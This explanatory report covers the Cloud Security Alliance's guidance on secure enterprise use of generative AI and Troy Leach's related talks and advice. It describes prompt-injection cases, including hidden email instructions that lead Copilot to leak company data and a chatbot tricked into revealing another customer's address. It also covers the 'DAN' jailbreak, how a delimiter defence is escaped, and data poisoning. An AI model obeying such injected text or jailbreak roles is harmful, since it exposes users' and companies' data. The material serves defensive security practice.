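# Troy Leach and the Cloud Security Alliance's guidance on secure enterprise use of generative AI

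## Who Troy Leach is and how the Cloud Security Alliance came to write AI guidance

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) is a non-profit organization that publishes security guidance for companies that rent computing over the internet. It also certifies the people who secure these services and the firms that sell them. CSA started in 2009, and since 2023 it has also written about generative AI, which produces text, code, images or other content in response to a request. Its papers explain how companies can let staff use these tools, split the security work with a supplier, and check that the work has been done. Troy Leach, CSA's chief strategy officer, has presented this work to security practitioners.

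Leach's background is in payment cards. According to Terrapinn's conference biography, *Troy Leach* (2025), he was working for American Express when he helped set up the PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the security rules for handling card data. He was the first chair of its technical working group, then one of its first employees, and he oversaw its standards for more than 15 years as chief technology officer and chief standards architect. He also oversaw early programmes that approve outside firms to assess and scan companies against those rules. CSA works in much the same way, with written requirements and outsiders who check compliance. Leach has also testified in US congressional hearings on payment security, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's own biography, *Troy Leach*.

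In August 2022 the Cloud Security Alliance announced Leach as chief strategy officer, after five months as an adviser. The announcement listed his responsibilities as corporate strategy, payments, cryptocurrency, government activities and serving as a featured speaker. It did not mention AI; ChatGPT came out three months later. *Cloud Security Alliance names Troy Leach to AI body* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he also became executive director of the CSAI Foundation, a non-profit for AI security and safety that CSA had launched that March.

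### The basic terms

Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company pastes a customer's medical file into ChatGPT and asks for a summary. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text to generate text. For the insurer, it is a public model because anyone can use it and the insurer does not control how the service handles data. A private model would run under the insurer's controls, for instance on its own servers with its own rules about what to keep. If the insurer does not know about the pasting or never approved it, this is shadow AI, which Leach calls "shadow access". If the file contains a hidden instruction to recommend payment and the model follows it, this is prompt injection, in which text in a model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's.

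A control is a specific technical or organizational safeguard that an auditor can check. A filter that blocks uploads of medical records is a control, but "Be careful with customer data" is too vague to be one. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) catalogues controls for AI systems in its AI Controls Matrix (AICM). *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, published by CSA, includes an AICM control that requires a provider to define and run a process for managing audits. The auditor begins by looking for the procedures. CSA also runs STAR, a public registry of providers' security self-assessments and audits, where a hospital choosing between two storage services can look up both. STAR for AI extends the registry to AI.

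A shared responsibility model divides security duties between the provider of a service and its customer. *AI Organizational Responsibilities* (Huang and Huang, 2024) applies this model to AI for the three usual ways of renting computing. A company that subscribes to a finished AI application is mostly responsible for configuring it, while the provider runs and secures the infrastructure. A company that builds on a provider's platform is also responsible for using the model safely and for training data. A company that rents only the underlying machines manages the model, the data and the security of the whole stack. Within one company, a RACI table lists who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. For the test of a new chatbot, an engineer might be responsible, the head of security accountable, the lawyers consulted and the help desk informed.

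### How CSA makes a paper

Volunteers write most of CSA's guidance. *CSA Research* describes the results as "vendor-neutral and consensus driven" and credits the subject experts who join its working groups. In April 2025, the page for one group, *AI Organizational Responsibilities*, invited anyone to take part, even just to listen, and suggested that spending 15 minutes on a nearly finished draft would help. The group met by video call every two weeks. *Research Working Groups*, on CSA's site, now lists it as inactive.

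Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA Announces the Newly Created Research Lifecycle* (2014) first set out the procedure, from initial idea to release. The current version, Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA Research Lifecycle* (2026), allows one to four months for a proposal and another one to four for CSA's advisory groups to approve a plan. Drafting takes four to twelve months. Review takes one to three months, with the draft going to the working group, then CSA's advisory councils, then the public. Copyediting and a final internal check take another month. On that timetable a paper takes between eight months and two years, and one that took two years would describe AI products that their makers have since replaced. But groups can move faster. The responsibilities group scheduled its first call for 20 November 2023, and its first paper appeared in May 2024.

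"Peer review" here is looser than at a scientific journal. Anyone may comment on the public draft, and the authors decide what to do with the comments. The lifecycle ends with an evaluation of "publication analytics", but no step tests whether the advice works. Many practitioners read the same text and object to what looks wrong to them, which is a fair way to catch impractical advice but does not reliably show whether a safeguard prevents incidents.

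In 2026, CSA also released research notes written with help from AI and marked as not having passed its official review. Both these notes and the working groups' papers carry CSA's name, so anyone citing "CSA guidance" to an auditor or a board should check which kind of document it is.

### The AI Safety Initiative and its partners

CSA formalized its AI work on 12 December 2023, when it announced the AI Safety Initiative in partnership with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Cloud Security Alliance, 2023). Experts from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and from other governments also took part. More than 1,500 people had joined, the most for any project in CSA's 14 years. Caleb Sima, a security executive, chaired the initiative, which had four working groups: AI Technology and Risk, AI Governance and Compliance, AI Controls, and AI Organizational Responsibilities.

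The five partners sell the services that the guidance covers. A list of what customers should demand from a model provider affects the partners' costs, and a division of responsibilities helps determine whom a customer can blame after a leak. CSA was open about the arrangement. SecurityWeek's *New AI Safety Initiative Aims to Set Responsible Standards for Artificial Intelligence* quoted its aim of complementing government programmes "with a healthy degree of industry self-regulation". There is also a decent case for involving the providers, since they know how their systems work and a standard that all five ignored would not help their customers much.

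Commercial interests also enter in smaller ways. CSA's lifecycle lists "sponsorship outreach" as a step of the review stage, so CSA can talk to sponsors before the draft is final. The responsibilities group's page told companies that wanted to become "Premier AI Safety Ambassadors" to write to the sales department. Among the volunteers, Ken Huang, a co-chair of that group, works for a firm that sells training and consulting on generative AI security, while Chris Kirschke, another contributor, came from the buyers' side, having handled information security at the supermarket company Albertsons.

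None of this shows that a sponsor or partner changed any recommendation. A public record of who asked for each change would largely settle the question, but the lifecycle does not require one.

The CSAI Foundation has the same problem. At its launch in March 2026, Cloud Security Alliance (2026) presented it as the next step for the AI Safety Initiative, which had produced over 30 white papers, the AICM, STAR for AI and a professional certificate. The foundation concentrates on agents, AI systems that act on their own, for example by making payments. Its six programmes include threat monitoring, best practices and certification. It describes itself in the same sentence as "an independent foundation" and as an initiative of CSA. It may well be a separate legal body, but CSA's chief executive announced its director, who came from CSA's management. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder,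 supported the launch. Cloud Security Alliance's *Qualys, Rubrik, and Zscaler Join CSAI Foundation as Vanguard Members* (2026) lists the three security vendors alongside Coefficient Giving as "Vanguard" members. Rubrik, whose business includes data recovery, is also lead founding partner of a foundation programme on protecting and recovering data in the age of AI agents.

### Leach's 2023 keynote

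Qualys, another of those three vendors, hosted a keynote by Leach in 2023. His slides, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Mariner Guide to Protecting Regulated Data in Cloud and AI*, date from when CSA had yet to produce its planned AI controls framework. Leach, a scuba diver, compares generative AI to deep water. According to its subtitle, the guide "can't be completed".

Leach proposes thinking about generative AI with ideas from CSA's 2009 archive. The first is a layered model of the cloud, which lets a company ask where in the stack a risk sits. Leach adds shared responsibility, then control frameworks and strategies for managing risk. The slides also contain a forecast that the big cloud infrastructure companies would dominate the supply of LLMs, because they can add computing power most efficiently, and that ordinary business software would use LLMs everywhere. If so, most companies would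 get generative AI from cloud suppliers, under the kind of contract they already know how to manage, so it makes sense to reuse ideas about the cloud.

Nine questions follow, under three headings, and the slides leave them open:

- On pre-training, Leach asks how to train a model so that it resists jailbreaking (tricks that get it to ignore its safety rules), distillation attacks (copying a model by training another on its answers) and data poisoning (planting bad examples in the training data). The other two questions concern leaks of sensitive data and its retention by third parties, and how much to invest in fine-tuning and against abuse of the deployed model.
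- On prompts, the slides ask how the model will react to role-playing, to the operator's standing instructions and to various instructions from users. They also ask about output formats that steer the response, and about the right settings for temperature, which governs how random the answers are, and for their maximum length.
- Under "Untraining and Guardrails" come the questions of how to eliminate parts of a dataset, how to make sure that the filters on incoming requests work, and what limits to put on responses.

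A company that only subscribes to a chatbot can do nothing about several of these. For example, it cannot train the model to resist jailbreaks. It can, however, negotiate how long the provider keeps its data and restrict what staff enter. The cloud comparison helps here because it divides a confusing list into the provider's work and the customer's, which gives the customer's security team a place to start.

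Leach ended the talk with a checklist for AI, based on the one recreational divers use to check each other's equipment before they enter the water. Divers remember theirs as BWRAF (buoyancy device, weights, releases, air, final check). Leach asked whether the company has accounted for its environment, whether the split of responsibilities suits its use, and whether it has the right technology and has set it up correctly. The company should also check its most vital controls often, be ready to respond to an issue, and have its business units, partners and STAR assessor prepared. These are good questions for a project team, but they have no thresholds, so two teams with very different standards could both answer yes to all of them. Leach's closing advice was "Let STAR be a guide", though STAR for AI did not yet exist.

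The cloud comparison does not hold for deletion. A storage provider can erase a departing customer's files because each file has a location. Personal data in a trained model has no such location, because training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights slightly for each example, and each weight is affected by many examples. The dependable way to remove one person's records is to retrain the model without them, at roughly the original cost. Quicker methods exist, but it is hard to prove that they leave nothing behind. Leach seems to have seen the difficulty: besides the question about eliminating parts of a dataset, he warns in an early slide of an attack surface where it is hard to find the "database" that things come from. The comparison still holds for stored chats and for documents that a model looks up when it answers, since those remain ordinary files.

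The cloud security approach also deals poorly with prompt injection. Cloud security relies on permissions that keep commands separate from data, but an LLM receives both as one stream of text and can mistake one for the other. LLMs are also harder to audit. An auditor can confirm that a disk is encrypted, but an LLM may refuse a dangerous request once and grant it the next time. By 2026 CSA had itself partly moved away from this approach. Lagonsin sees the creation of the foundation and Leach's appointment as part of a shift among security bodies away from treating AI risk solely as an extension of cloud security.

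### Who wrote the papers

Leach's name and contact details are on the keynote slides. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Security Implications of ChatGPT* (2023) acknowledges nine people, four of them CSA staff, but not Leach.

The later papers that list their contributors don't name Leach among them either. The core security paper of May 2024 names Jerry Huang and Ken Huang as lead authors, along with 47 reviewers and five CSA staff. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Organizational Responsibilities* (2024), the October paper on governance and culture, acknowledges ten people. Schwenger and Mittal (2025), *AI 模型风险管理框架*, the Chinese edition of CSA's framework for managing the risks of AI models, reproduces the full credits of the English edition: two lead authors, four other contributors, more than a dozen reviewers, two co-chairs and three staff.

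The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Organizational Responsibilities* (2025), its January paper on AI tools, lists no contributors. The Alliance's announcement named Michael Roza as a lead author, but the other contributors are unknown. It is also unclear whether Leach contributed to the AICM.

These lists credit reviewers and research staff as well as authors, so Leach would probably appear in them if he had formally contributed. His job included supporting CSA's research, and he may have influenced which subjects it took up. But the papers' wording is the work of their authors and working groups, and Leach's recommendations in talks and interviews are his own unless a paper makes the same point.

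## The 2023 ChatGPT paper and Leach's advice on public chatbots

CSA's first paper on generative AI, "Security Implications of ChatGPT", came out in April 2023, months before the AI Safety Initiative existed. Jim Reavis, CSA's co-founder and chief executive, had suggested it that January in *Hi ChatGPT, please help Cybersecurity* (Reavis, 2023). He wanted a white paper "in short order" on four questions: how attackers could use ChatGPT, how defenders could use it, how someone could attack ChatGPT itself, and how a business could use it securely. He also had ChatGPT write a first draft. It is unclear how much of that draft survived, but the published paper quotes ChatGPT at length, beginning with its description of itself.

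The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) released a near-final draft of its ChatGPT paper, called a "release candidate", at the RSA Conference in San Francisco on 24 April 2023, and dates the final version to 2 August. The first public text took less than twelve weeks, much faster than CSA's current procedure allows. At the launch, Reavis said he expected companies to adopt AI much as they had adopted the cloud, mostly as a service from a supplier. Leach based his keynote that year on the same idea.

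### What attackers and defenders could do with ChatGPT

*ChatGPT的安全影响* (Seifried, Heide and colleagues, 2023), the Chinese edition of the April draft, describes five ways an attacker can use ChatGPT. CSA's English slides give the same ratings as the Chinese edition.

| Attacker's task | What ChatGPT contributes | Risk | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration: listing the systems on a network | Suggests which software probably runs on them | Medium | Low | High |
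| Foothold: getting first access | Points out flaws in program code | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Reconnaissance: studying the target | Collects public facts about an organization and its staff | Low | Medium | Low |
| Phishing: sending deceptive emails | Writes fluent, personal messages without spelling mistakes | Medium | Low | High |
| Polymorphic code: malware that changes its appearance | Produces many variants that do the same thing | High | High | Medium |

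These ratings are the authors' judgments, and no incident counts support them. Some are hard to follow. Reconnaissance is rated as having a low likelihood, for example, although the paper describes how easily Microsoft's Bing chatbot could list the banks in Kansas and then their executives. The ratings also apply to the models of early 2023, and models have since become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws.

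The part for defenders is longer and lists thirteen uses. In one example, several employees have opened a phishing email and nobody knows whether they gave away their passwords. ChatGPT writes a search for the ten most recent logins within 30 minutes of the email's arrival, then translates it into another query language. Other uses include explaining unfamiliar attack code, summarizing the security fixes in a software update, and working out what an undocumented script does. The paper rates ChatGPT's effectiveness for some of these uses, giving "medium" for reading old scripts and "low" for writing new ones.

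In another example, a user wants to stop staff from uploading confidential documents to OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service. ChatGPT's first answer is that Microsoft's data-classification tool cannot do this. Its second answer would block every upload. ChatGPT does not describe a rule that blocks only confidential files until the user suggests combining the two tools. Seifried and colleagues count this as a success, but a beginner who stopped at the second answer would have blocked legitimate uploads too.

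Sean Heide, who co-wrote the paper, was more enthusiastic in an interview for Route Fifty's *ChatGPT can rapidly build solutions for network defense* (2023). He compared ChatGPT to "a full-time analyst at a fraction of the cost", though he called the potential for inaccuracy "very high". The paper's comparison to an eager intern who sometimes lacks expertise is more useful, since most managers know to check an intern's work.

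### Attacks on ChatGPT itself

Seifried and colleagues discuss two defences against prompt injection but are unsure how well either works. A developer can mark off the material ChatGPT should process as a block of code, but an attacker who includes the closing mark can end the block early and add commands after it. The developer can instead put the material last, after a note that nothing in it counts as an instruction. Seifried and colleagues also describe users who got around ChatGPT's restrictions by having it play "DAN" (for "Do Anything Now"), a character with fewer rules.

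Much of this part, though, is about someone intercepting the conversation as the user connects, picks an old chat, types a question or receives the answer, which is a risk of using any website. *Using Security Controls to Mitigate Privacy Risk When Employees Use ChatGPT* (Adeleke, 2023) recounts a leak that March with a different cause. A software bug at OpenAI let some users see other people's chat histories, and possibly their names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. An encrypted connection does not prevent this kind of leak, because the service itself shows the data to the wrong person.

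The 2023 ChatGPT paper ends with five attacks expected to cause trouble. The first, prompt injection that exposes a company's internal systems and data, has been the most accurate prediction. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a law firm, described an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant that began with a harmless-looking email containing hidden instructions. Copilot could follow them during a later, unrelated conversation and send out sensitive company data, even if the recipient never clicked on anything. The 2023 paper mostly covers attackers who type into a chatbot themselves. In the Copilot attack, the person typing is an authorized employee, so a stronger login would not have stopped it.

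Their warning about training data also still holds. They feared that attackers would plant data in a model's training set and doubted that anyone could remove it, which is still as hard as removing personal data. The other three risks are prompts that use up a service's capacity, support chatbots that people divert to other subjects, and defamatory answers. These are harder to judge because the paper gives no estimate of how often they would happen or what they would cost.

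### The six measures for companies

On safe use the paper is brief. The authors leave detailed usage policies to a follow-up and offer six measures for the meantime:

1. **Write a usage policy and train staff in it.** The policy should keep personal and other sensitive data out of the chatbot. It prevents careless leaks by people who would follow a rule if they knew it.
2. **Control access.** Only authorized staff may use the tool, and they log in with more than a password. This keeps out someone who has stolen a password and wants to read the company's chats.
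3. **Encrypt the connection.** Encryption stops outsiders from reading or changing messages on the way. It does nothing about the fake ChatGPT apps that the authors also mention, since a fake app can encrypt its traffic too.
4. **Monitor and audit use.** Regular review, partly automated, can reveal misuse. Often it does so only after the data has left.
5. **Encourage staff to report problems.** If an employee admits a mistake the same day, the company has a better chance of deleting the chat or warning the people affected.
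6. **Stay up to date.** This keeps the other five from going stale.

The sixth became relevant the same week CSA released the draft, when OpenAI announced a setting that let ChatGPT users keep their chats out of training, according to Gordon (2023) in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*.

Seifried and colleagues tell companies not to enter customer identity data into ChatGPT, because OpenAI had launched it to learn from its users and used their input to improve its models. They describe a more private option in OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, where a company can put the service on its own private network and limit who reaches it. Microsoft still kept requests and responses for 30 days to provide support and investigate abuse. Seifried and colleagues do not describe an equivalent from Google or Amazon. The Chinese edition credits an author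 with a Microsoft email address, Lars Ruddigkeit, whom CSA's English page does not list. CSA notes that volunteers made the translation outside its research procedure, so the difference may be clerical.

The paper also promised "a comprehensive ChatGPT usage policy". It is unclear whether CSA published one. Its later papers on organizational responsibilities are the most likely successors, but they cover AI in general.

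### How practitioners received the paper

The warmest response came from OODA Loop, a security analysis firm, in *The Cybersecurity Implications of ChatGPT and Enabling Secure Enterprise Use* (2023). Daniel Pereira, the firm's research director, reprinted the six measures and called the paper's conclusion "up to the minute, strident, confident, informative, and action-oriented". He vouched for the paper by citing his firm's October 2020 interview with Paul Kurtz, a member of CSA's board, so the review was not independent. The interview also took place two years before ChatGPT came out.

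On the online forum of ISC2, which certifies security professionals, a member called Caute_cautim recommended the paper twice. One post, which suggested that members could earn continuing-education credits for reading it, got no replies. In the other, *Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) guide to ChatGPT*, Caute_cautim wrote that the paper "includes some good guidance too". The only reply came from JoePete, who complained that CSA put such documents behind a login "in which they also collect marketing data". JoePete has a point, because CSA promises on its *AI Safety Initiative* page to make its best practices for AI freely available, and a document that requires contact details isn't entirely free.

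The remaining coverage is mostly summary. Barracuda's *Weighing the cybersecurity pros and cons of ChatGPT* (2023), on a security vendor's blog, repeats the paper's main points without testing them, and Route Fifty relied on an interview with one of the paper's authors. The record is very thin, with two recommendations from one forum member, one complaint, and no company reporting that it adopted the six measures or had fewer leaks afterwards. Some of it may already be hard to find, because ISC2 planned to close the forum in May 2026.

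### Leach's advice to the payments trade

Leach later gave his own advice to businesses that handle card payments in *Security Do’s, Don’ts and What-Were-They-Thinking Use Cases for AI*. The article has no date, but he mentions Colorado's AI law, which the state passed in May 2024. He likes chatbots and has ChatGPT summarize the daily news in the style of the comedian George Carlin, but he thinks even the best models behave like a "Genius 13-year-old", overconfident and without street smarts.

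Leach first recommends that every company, whatever its size, have an acceptable use policy, work out in advance what staff are likely to want from AI, and plan the security for those uses. Second, he recommends that companies monitor for "shadow access", because people who get comfortable with chatbots at home will try them at work, and follow new laws. He also suggests software that checks a model's output, which could catch an answer that reveals sensitive data, marketing copy that promotes a competitor (which he says has happened), or code that does not run.

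Leach also wants the company to confirm that the tools it has approved can do only what it intended. He encourages companies to use AI for defence, for instance to find flaws in code or unusual network traffic. One idea he passes on is a chatbot that detects when an employee has asked for data they should not see, asks why they need it, and explains the risk.

Both documents cover policy, monitoring and AI for defence, although the paper treats the last separately from its six measures. Leach does not mention encrypted connections or encouraging staff to report mistakes. The encryption omission is minor, since reputable chatbots encrypt their connections anyway. The lack of advice on reporting is a more serious gap, because monitoring misses a lot, including whatever people do on their own phones.

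In the 2023 paper, access control means deciding who may use the chatbot. Leach's main addition is a concern about what the chatbot may open on that person's behalf. This matters little for a public chatbot that receives only what someone pastes in, but a great deal for an assistant that can search the company's files.

### The incidents Leach cites

Leach supports his advice with three incidents but names no sources. Only the Samsung case is well documented. He describes a developer there putting proprietary code into ChatGPT to fix errors. Korean media reported this in spring 2023, and Gordon gives the same account, in which one employee uploaded confidential source code while trying to repair a database and another shared a whole meeting to get minutes. Adeleke adds a third case, involving measurement data from semiconductor equipment. According to Jo (2023), in *Samsung bans AI chatbots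 after leak*, all three occurred in the chip business, and it was unclear whether any other user had seen the material.

Samsung then temporarily banned generative AI on company computers in its consumer devices division. Bloomberg Law's *Samsung Bans Staff’s AI Use After Spotting ChatGPT Data Leak* (2023) reports, citing a company memo, that Samsung worried it could not easily retrieve or delete data on outside servers. Leach thinks a policy that all staff knew about could have prevented such leaks. That is plausible, especially since the headline of the Korean report Adeleke cites places the misuse just after Samsung unblocked ChatGPT. If so, staff were allowed to use the tool but entered data that was not safe to share. Samsung's memo also threatened violators with dismissal, which gives employees a strong reason to keep quiet about mistakes.

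In the second incident, Leach writes that sales teams uploaded customer spreadsheets to get forecasts and later found the information with a competitor who had asked a chatbot for potential customers. He names no company and gives no date. Adeleke, writing in December 2023, treats a leak to competitors through a chatbot as a risk but gives no example. Such a leak would require the provider to train on the spreadsheet, the model to memorize entries it may have seen only once, and the competitor's question to get the model to reproduce them. This is possible, but the sales team would also need to know where the competitor's list came from, and many customer lists overlap with what anyone can find in a trade directory. Because Leach gives no source, the story is best read as an illustration.

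In the third incident, Leach says that a cybersecurity firm audited hundreds of thousands of Copilot "instances" and found that about half had more privileges than the employee should have had, so staff could ask for everyone's salary. He does not name the firm. He may mean a 2024 study by the security company Zenity, but CIO Influence's *Zenity Research Finds 62 Percent of Copilots and Low-Code Apps Contain Security* reports a different measure, vulnerabilities in 62% of the apps. The problem is real, and in August 2024, Willison (2024) explained it with the same salary example in *Top companies ground Microsoft Copilot over data governance concerns*. Copilot can read whatever the employee's account can read, and in many companies those permissions are too broad. Few people stumbled on the salary file before Copilot, but now they can get its contents by asking.

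This warning is still current. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* reports a July 2026 survey in which two-thirds of organizations had delayed or cancelled Copilot because it might expose confidential data. The survey came from CoreView, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, so the exact share deserves some caution.

### A customer spreadsheet, step by step

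A salesperson might give a chatbot a spreadsheet of customers' names, contact details and two years of orders to predict which customers will leave next quarter. Sharing customer data this way is common enough. Adeleke cites a count by the security company Cyberhaven of 173 uploads of customer data to ChatGPT per 100,000 employees, but doesn't say over what period.

Under the 2023 paper, the salesperson should not upload the file to ordinary ChatGPT. The usage policy forbids personal data, and the advice on ChatGPT specifically rules out customer identities. If the salesperson uploads the file anyway, encryption protects it in transit, but OpenAI still receives data it should not have. Monitoring may reveal the upload, and the salesperson may report it. The paper suggests using the Azure service instead, if the employer has it.

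Leach's answer is that the company should have foreseen the request and approved a tool for it, since forecasting sales is an obvious use of AI. Otherwise the salesperson may well use a personal account at home. If the approved tool can search company files, the company should also check that it cannot open the other regions' customer lists. The company can then check the forecast for customer details before it goes into a presentation.

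Under the providers' 2026 terms, how data is used depends heavily on the type of account. ChatGPT trains on conversations unless the user opts out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. This applies to the Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, and opting out covers only new conversations. A salesperson who uploads the file on Monday and opts out on Tuesday has therefore not withdrawn it. OpenAI does not train by default on inputs or outputs from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or the API, which lets a company build the model into its own software, though an organization can choose to share that data.

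Anthropic also has different terms for personal accounts and commercial products. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company uses chats on its Free, Pro and Max plans to improve its models if the user allows it. It may also use conversations flagged for safety review, including to train the models that enforce its rules. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists further changes from July 2026 that apply only to consumer accounts, so a company that tolerates personal accounts has to keep checking the terms for changes.

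A business account therefore removes most of the worry that the list will be used for training, which is the main way a competitor could get it from a model. The provider still receives the data, and a bug or break-in could expose it. The company also needs a contract that allows the provider to process its customers' personal data.

An easier precaution, which neither document suggests, is to remove the names, email addresses and phone numbers from the spreadsheet first. The forecast needs only customer numbers and order histories, and the salesperson can match the numbers to names afterwards. Someone who knows the trade might still recognize a very large customer from its orders, so the stripped file belongs in the business account too.

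## The papers on who is responsible for AI security inside a company

The six measures of 2023 describe what a company should do about ChatGPT. Between May 2024 and January 2025, CSA's working group on AI Organizational Responsibilities published three papers on who should do such work. They divide AI security into duties, 35 in the first paper, and suggest job roles for most of them. The papers are mainly useful to heads of information security, although the first also lists investors and the general public among its intended readers.

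### What each paper covers

The May 2024 paper on core security covers the data that goes into a model, the model itself, and flaws in the software around it. Huang and Huang want companies to encrypt all of this data, in storage and in transit, with keys of at least 256 bits. They recommend testing a new model with a small group of users before releasing it to everyone, and keeping the ability to switch back to the old one. Companies should also keep an inventory of their models, datasets and software libraries, because they can't fix a flaw in something they don't know they are using. Much of this advice is for companies that train or host models, so a firm that only subscribes to a chatbot can skip most of it.

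The October 2024 paper covers risk management, governance and compliance, staff training, and shadow AI. It recommends rehearsing attacks, for example by having testers plant false records in training data to see whether anyone notices. To reduce shadow AI, it suggests a central platform with approved tools and an efficient way to request others, so that staff have less reason to break the rules. This fits Leach's advice to work out in advance what staff will want. The paper also recommends a confidential channel for reporting unapproved use, and warns that intrusive monitoring damages trust.

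The January 2025 paper, on tools and applications, covers the security of LLM applications, supplier management, employees' use of generative AI, and its use by the teams that watch for attacks, according to the announcement by the Cloud Security Alliance (2025). Rempe (2025) summarizes some of its recommendations in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*, a post on CSA's blog. Against prompt injection, companies should filter inputs to the model, run simulated attacks, and limit who can use or change the prompt interface. For suppliers, they should list every component, check it for known flaws, and pin its version so that an update doesn't change the application unnoticed. Companies should also treat the model's output as untrusted and have a person review high-risk answers. The advice on output is probably the most valuable, because filters miss some injections and a review can still catch the result.

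### The template, applied to personal data

All three papers use the same template with six fields. Here is how Huang and Huang fill it in for removing personal details from training data:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evaluation criteria | Cut identifiable personal data by 99%, with the strictest treatment for direct identifiers such as names and card numbers |
| RACI | Responsible: data custodian. Accountable: chief privacy officer. Consulted: data protection officers and the legal, security and data governance teams. Informed: IT team and data scientist |
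| Implementation | Mask or replace sensitive values; add statistical noise (differential privacy); make each record look the same as several others on details such as age and postcode (k-anonymity) |
| Continuous monitoring | Regularly assess whether these techniques work |
| Access control | Restrict who can reach the anonymization rules and the tools that turn pseudonyms back into names |
| Standards and laws | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and guidance on replacing sensitive values with tokens in the cloud |

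The duty covers two methods. Anonymization permanently removes the link to a person, so the GDPR no longer applies to the result. Pseudonymization replaces a name with a code that someone can still match to the person. The salesperson's spreadsheet with customer numbers is pseudonymized, so it still counts as personal data.

The access control entry matters a lot for pseudonymized data, since anyone who gets the matching table can undo the protection. The 99% target is less helpful. Huang and Huang explain that someone could identify patients in "anonymous" medical records by matching details such as age, postcode and gender with a public voter register. A company could therefore delete nearly every name and card number, report that it had met the target, and still leave many patients identifiable. The paper also doesn't specify what the 99% is a percentage of. If it means 99% of people,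 a retailer with a million customers could meet the target and still leave 10,000 of them exposed.

Other targets have similar problems. One is "less than 0.5% unauthorized data access incidents yearly," with no explanation of what the percentage is measured against. Another is "at least a good percentage decrease" in unneeded data. In a Cloud Security Alliance post (2024), Jerry Huang described the paper as groundwork for developing better metrics, which is fair. A company should write its own targets before an auditor holds it to the paper's.

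The RACI entries are more useful, but they don't always agree. A RACI table normally names one accountable person per task, so that nobody can shift responsibility to someone else. For the inventory of AI systems, the May paper makes the chief information officer or the chief technology officer accountable, while the October paper makes the chief data officer and the chief information security officer jointly accountable. A company that followed both papers could have three or four accountable executives for the same task.

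Some entries are nearly empty. For threat modelling (working out how someone might attack a system), the October paper advises companies to designate key personnel but doesn't suggest whom. By contrast, its table for AI audits calls for informing the board of directors about all 14 tasks, including tests of how well a model resists attack, though most boards would do better with a summary.

### An illustration: a retailer's support assistant

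A hypothetical retailer with 400 employees puts a support assistant on its website. The assistant runs on another company's model, which the retailer reaches over the internet. It can look up orders and explain the returns policy but cannot issue refunds.

Huang and Huang sort the work into three layers. Here, the model provider handles the platform layer, which includes training and securing the model and running the underlying computers. The retailer has to handle the other two. The application layer includes the assistant's design, its connection to the order database, and checks on its inputs and outputs. The usage layer covers staff training, rules for acceptable use, and logins. Under the definition in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), the retailer is an application provider because it builds an application for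 end users on top of a model.

Suppose a shopper types an instruction that tricks a store's chatbot into showing a stranger's order and home address. *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI, examines a very similar case. Anthropic, Cisco, IBM and Meta, among others, contributed to the industry group's framework. Under the framework, the model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to such prompt injections and for documenting known weaknesses, while the company hosting the model is responsible for protecting the infrastructure. The application's developer is responsible for guardrails and data access, and the company that deploys the chatbot is responsible for the rules on what data it may access.

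The retailer is both developer and deployer, so it is responsible for most of the repair. The best fix is to give the assistant access only to the logged-in customer's orders. An attacker could still trick the model, but would see only their own orders. The model provider can't make this change because it doesn't control the retailer's database.

The retailer's table might look like this:

| Task | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
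|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the assistant to the logged-in customer's orders | Software team | Head of software | Privacy officer | Customer service |
| Test for prompt injection before launch and after each model update | Security team | Head of security | Software team, model provider | Customer service |
| Decide what the assistant may promise | Customer service managers | Head of customer service | Lawyers | Software team |
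| Check a sample of answers every week | Customer service staff | Head of customer service | Software team | Head of security |
| Switch the assistant off after a serious error | Engineer on call | Head of security | Head of customer service | Lawyers, model provider |

Companies easily overlook the decision about what a chatbot may promise because it doesn't look like a security task. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. Customers of a car dealership got its chatbot to agree to sell a new Chevy Tahoe for one dollar. The Coalition attributes both incidents to the fact that no one was clearly responsible for what the chatbot could promise. At the retailer, the head of customer service already decides what human staff can offer, so the same person should decide for the assistant.

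### Small firms

This retailer has a security team, a privacy officer and lawyers, but a shop with twelve employees may have one person who looks after the computers. The template lists eight roles for the task of removing personal details from training data, and that person would have to fill all of them, whether the role is marked responsible, accountable, consulted or informed.

Huang and Huang describe the roles they list as "for reference only" and advise companies to list the duties first, then match people to them, with overlaps where necessary. In the same 2024 post, Nick Hamilton, a co-chair of the working group who led governance, risk and compliance at OpenAI, called the RACI model a starting point. The October paper suggests that companies start with high-risk areas when closing gaps in their control of shadow AI.

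That helps, but a small firm must still work out which of several dozen duties it can ignore. A table with one name in every box also provides no check on that person's work, and it fails when the person quits. IT Brew's *Who really controls AI in an organization* (2025) describes the second problem. Zander Deitz of Productiv, which sells software for managing AI subscriptions, told IT Brew that good documentation lets a successor take over.

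A small firm would usually do better to buy a finished assistant, because the supplier then does most of the technical work. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) still makes the firm, as an "AI customer," responsible for the controls within its own organization. A one-page list might be enough, covering the AI accounts the firm pays for, the data staff may enter, and whom to call when something goes wrong. The owner should be accountable for what the assistant can access and what commitments it can make, and whoever looks after the computers can do the rest.

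### Agents that act on their own

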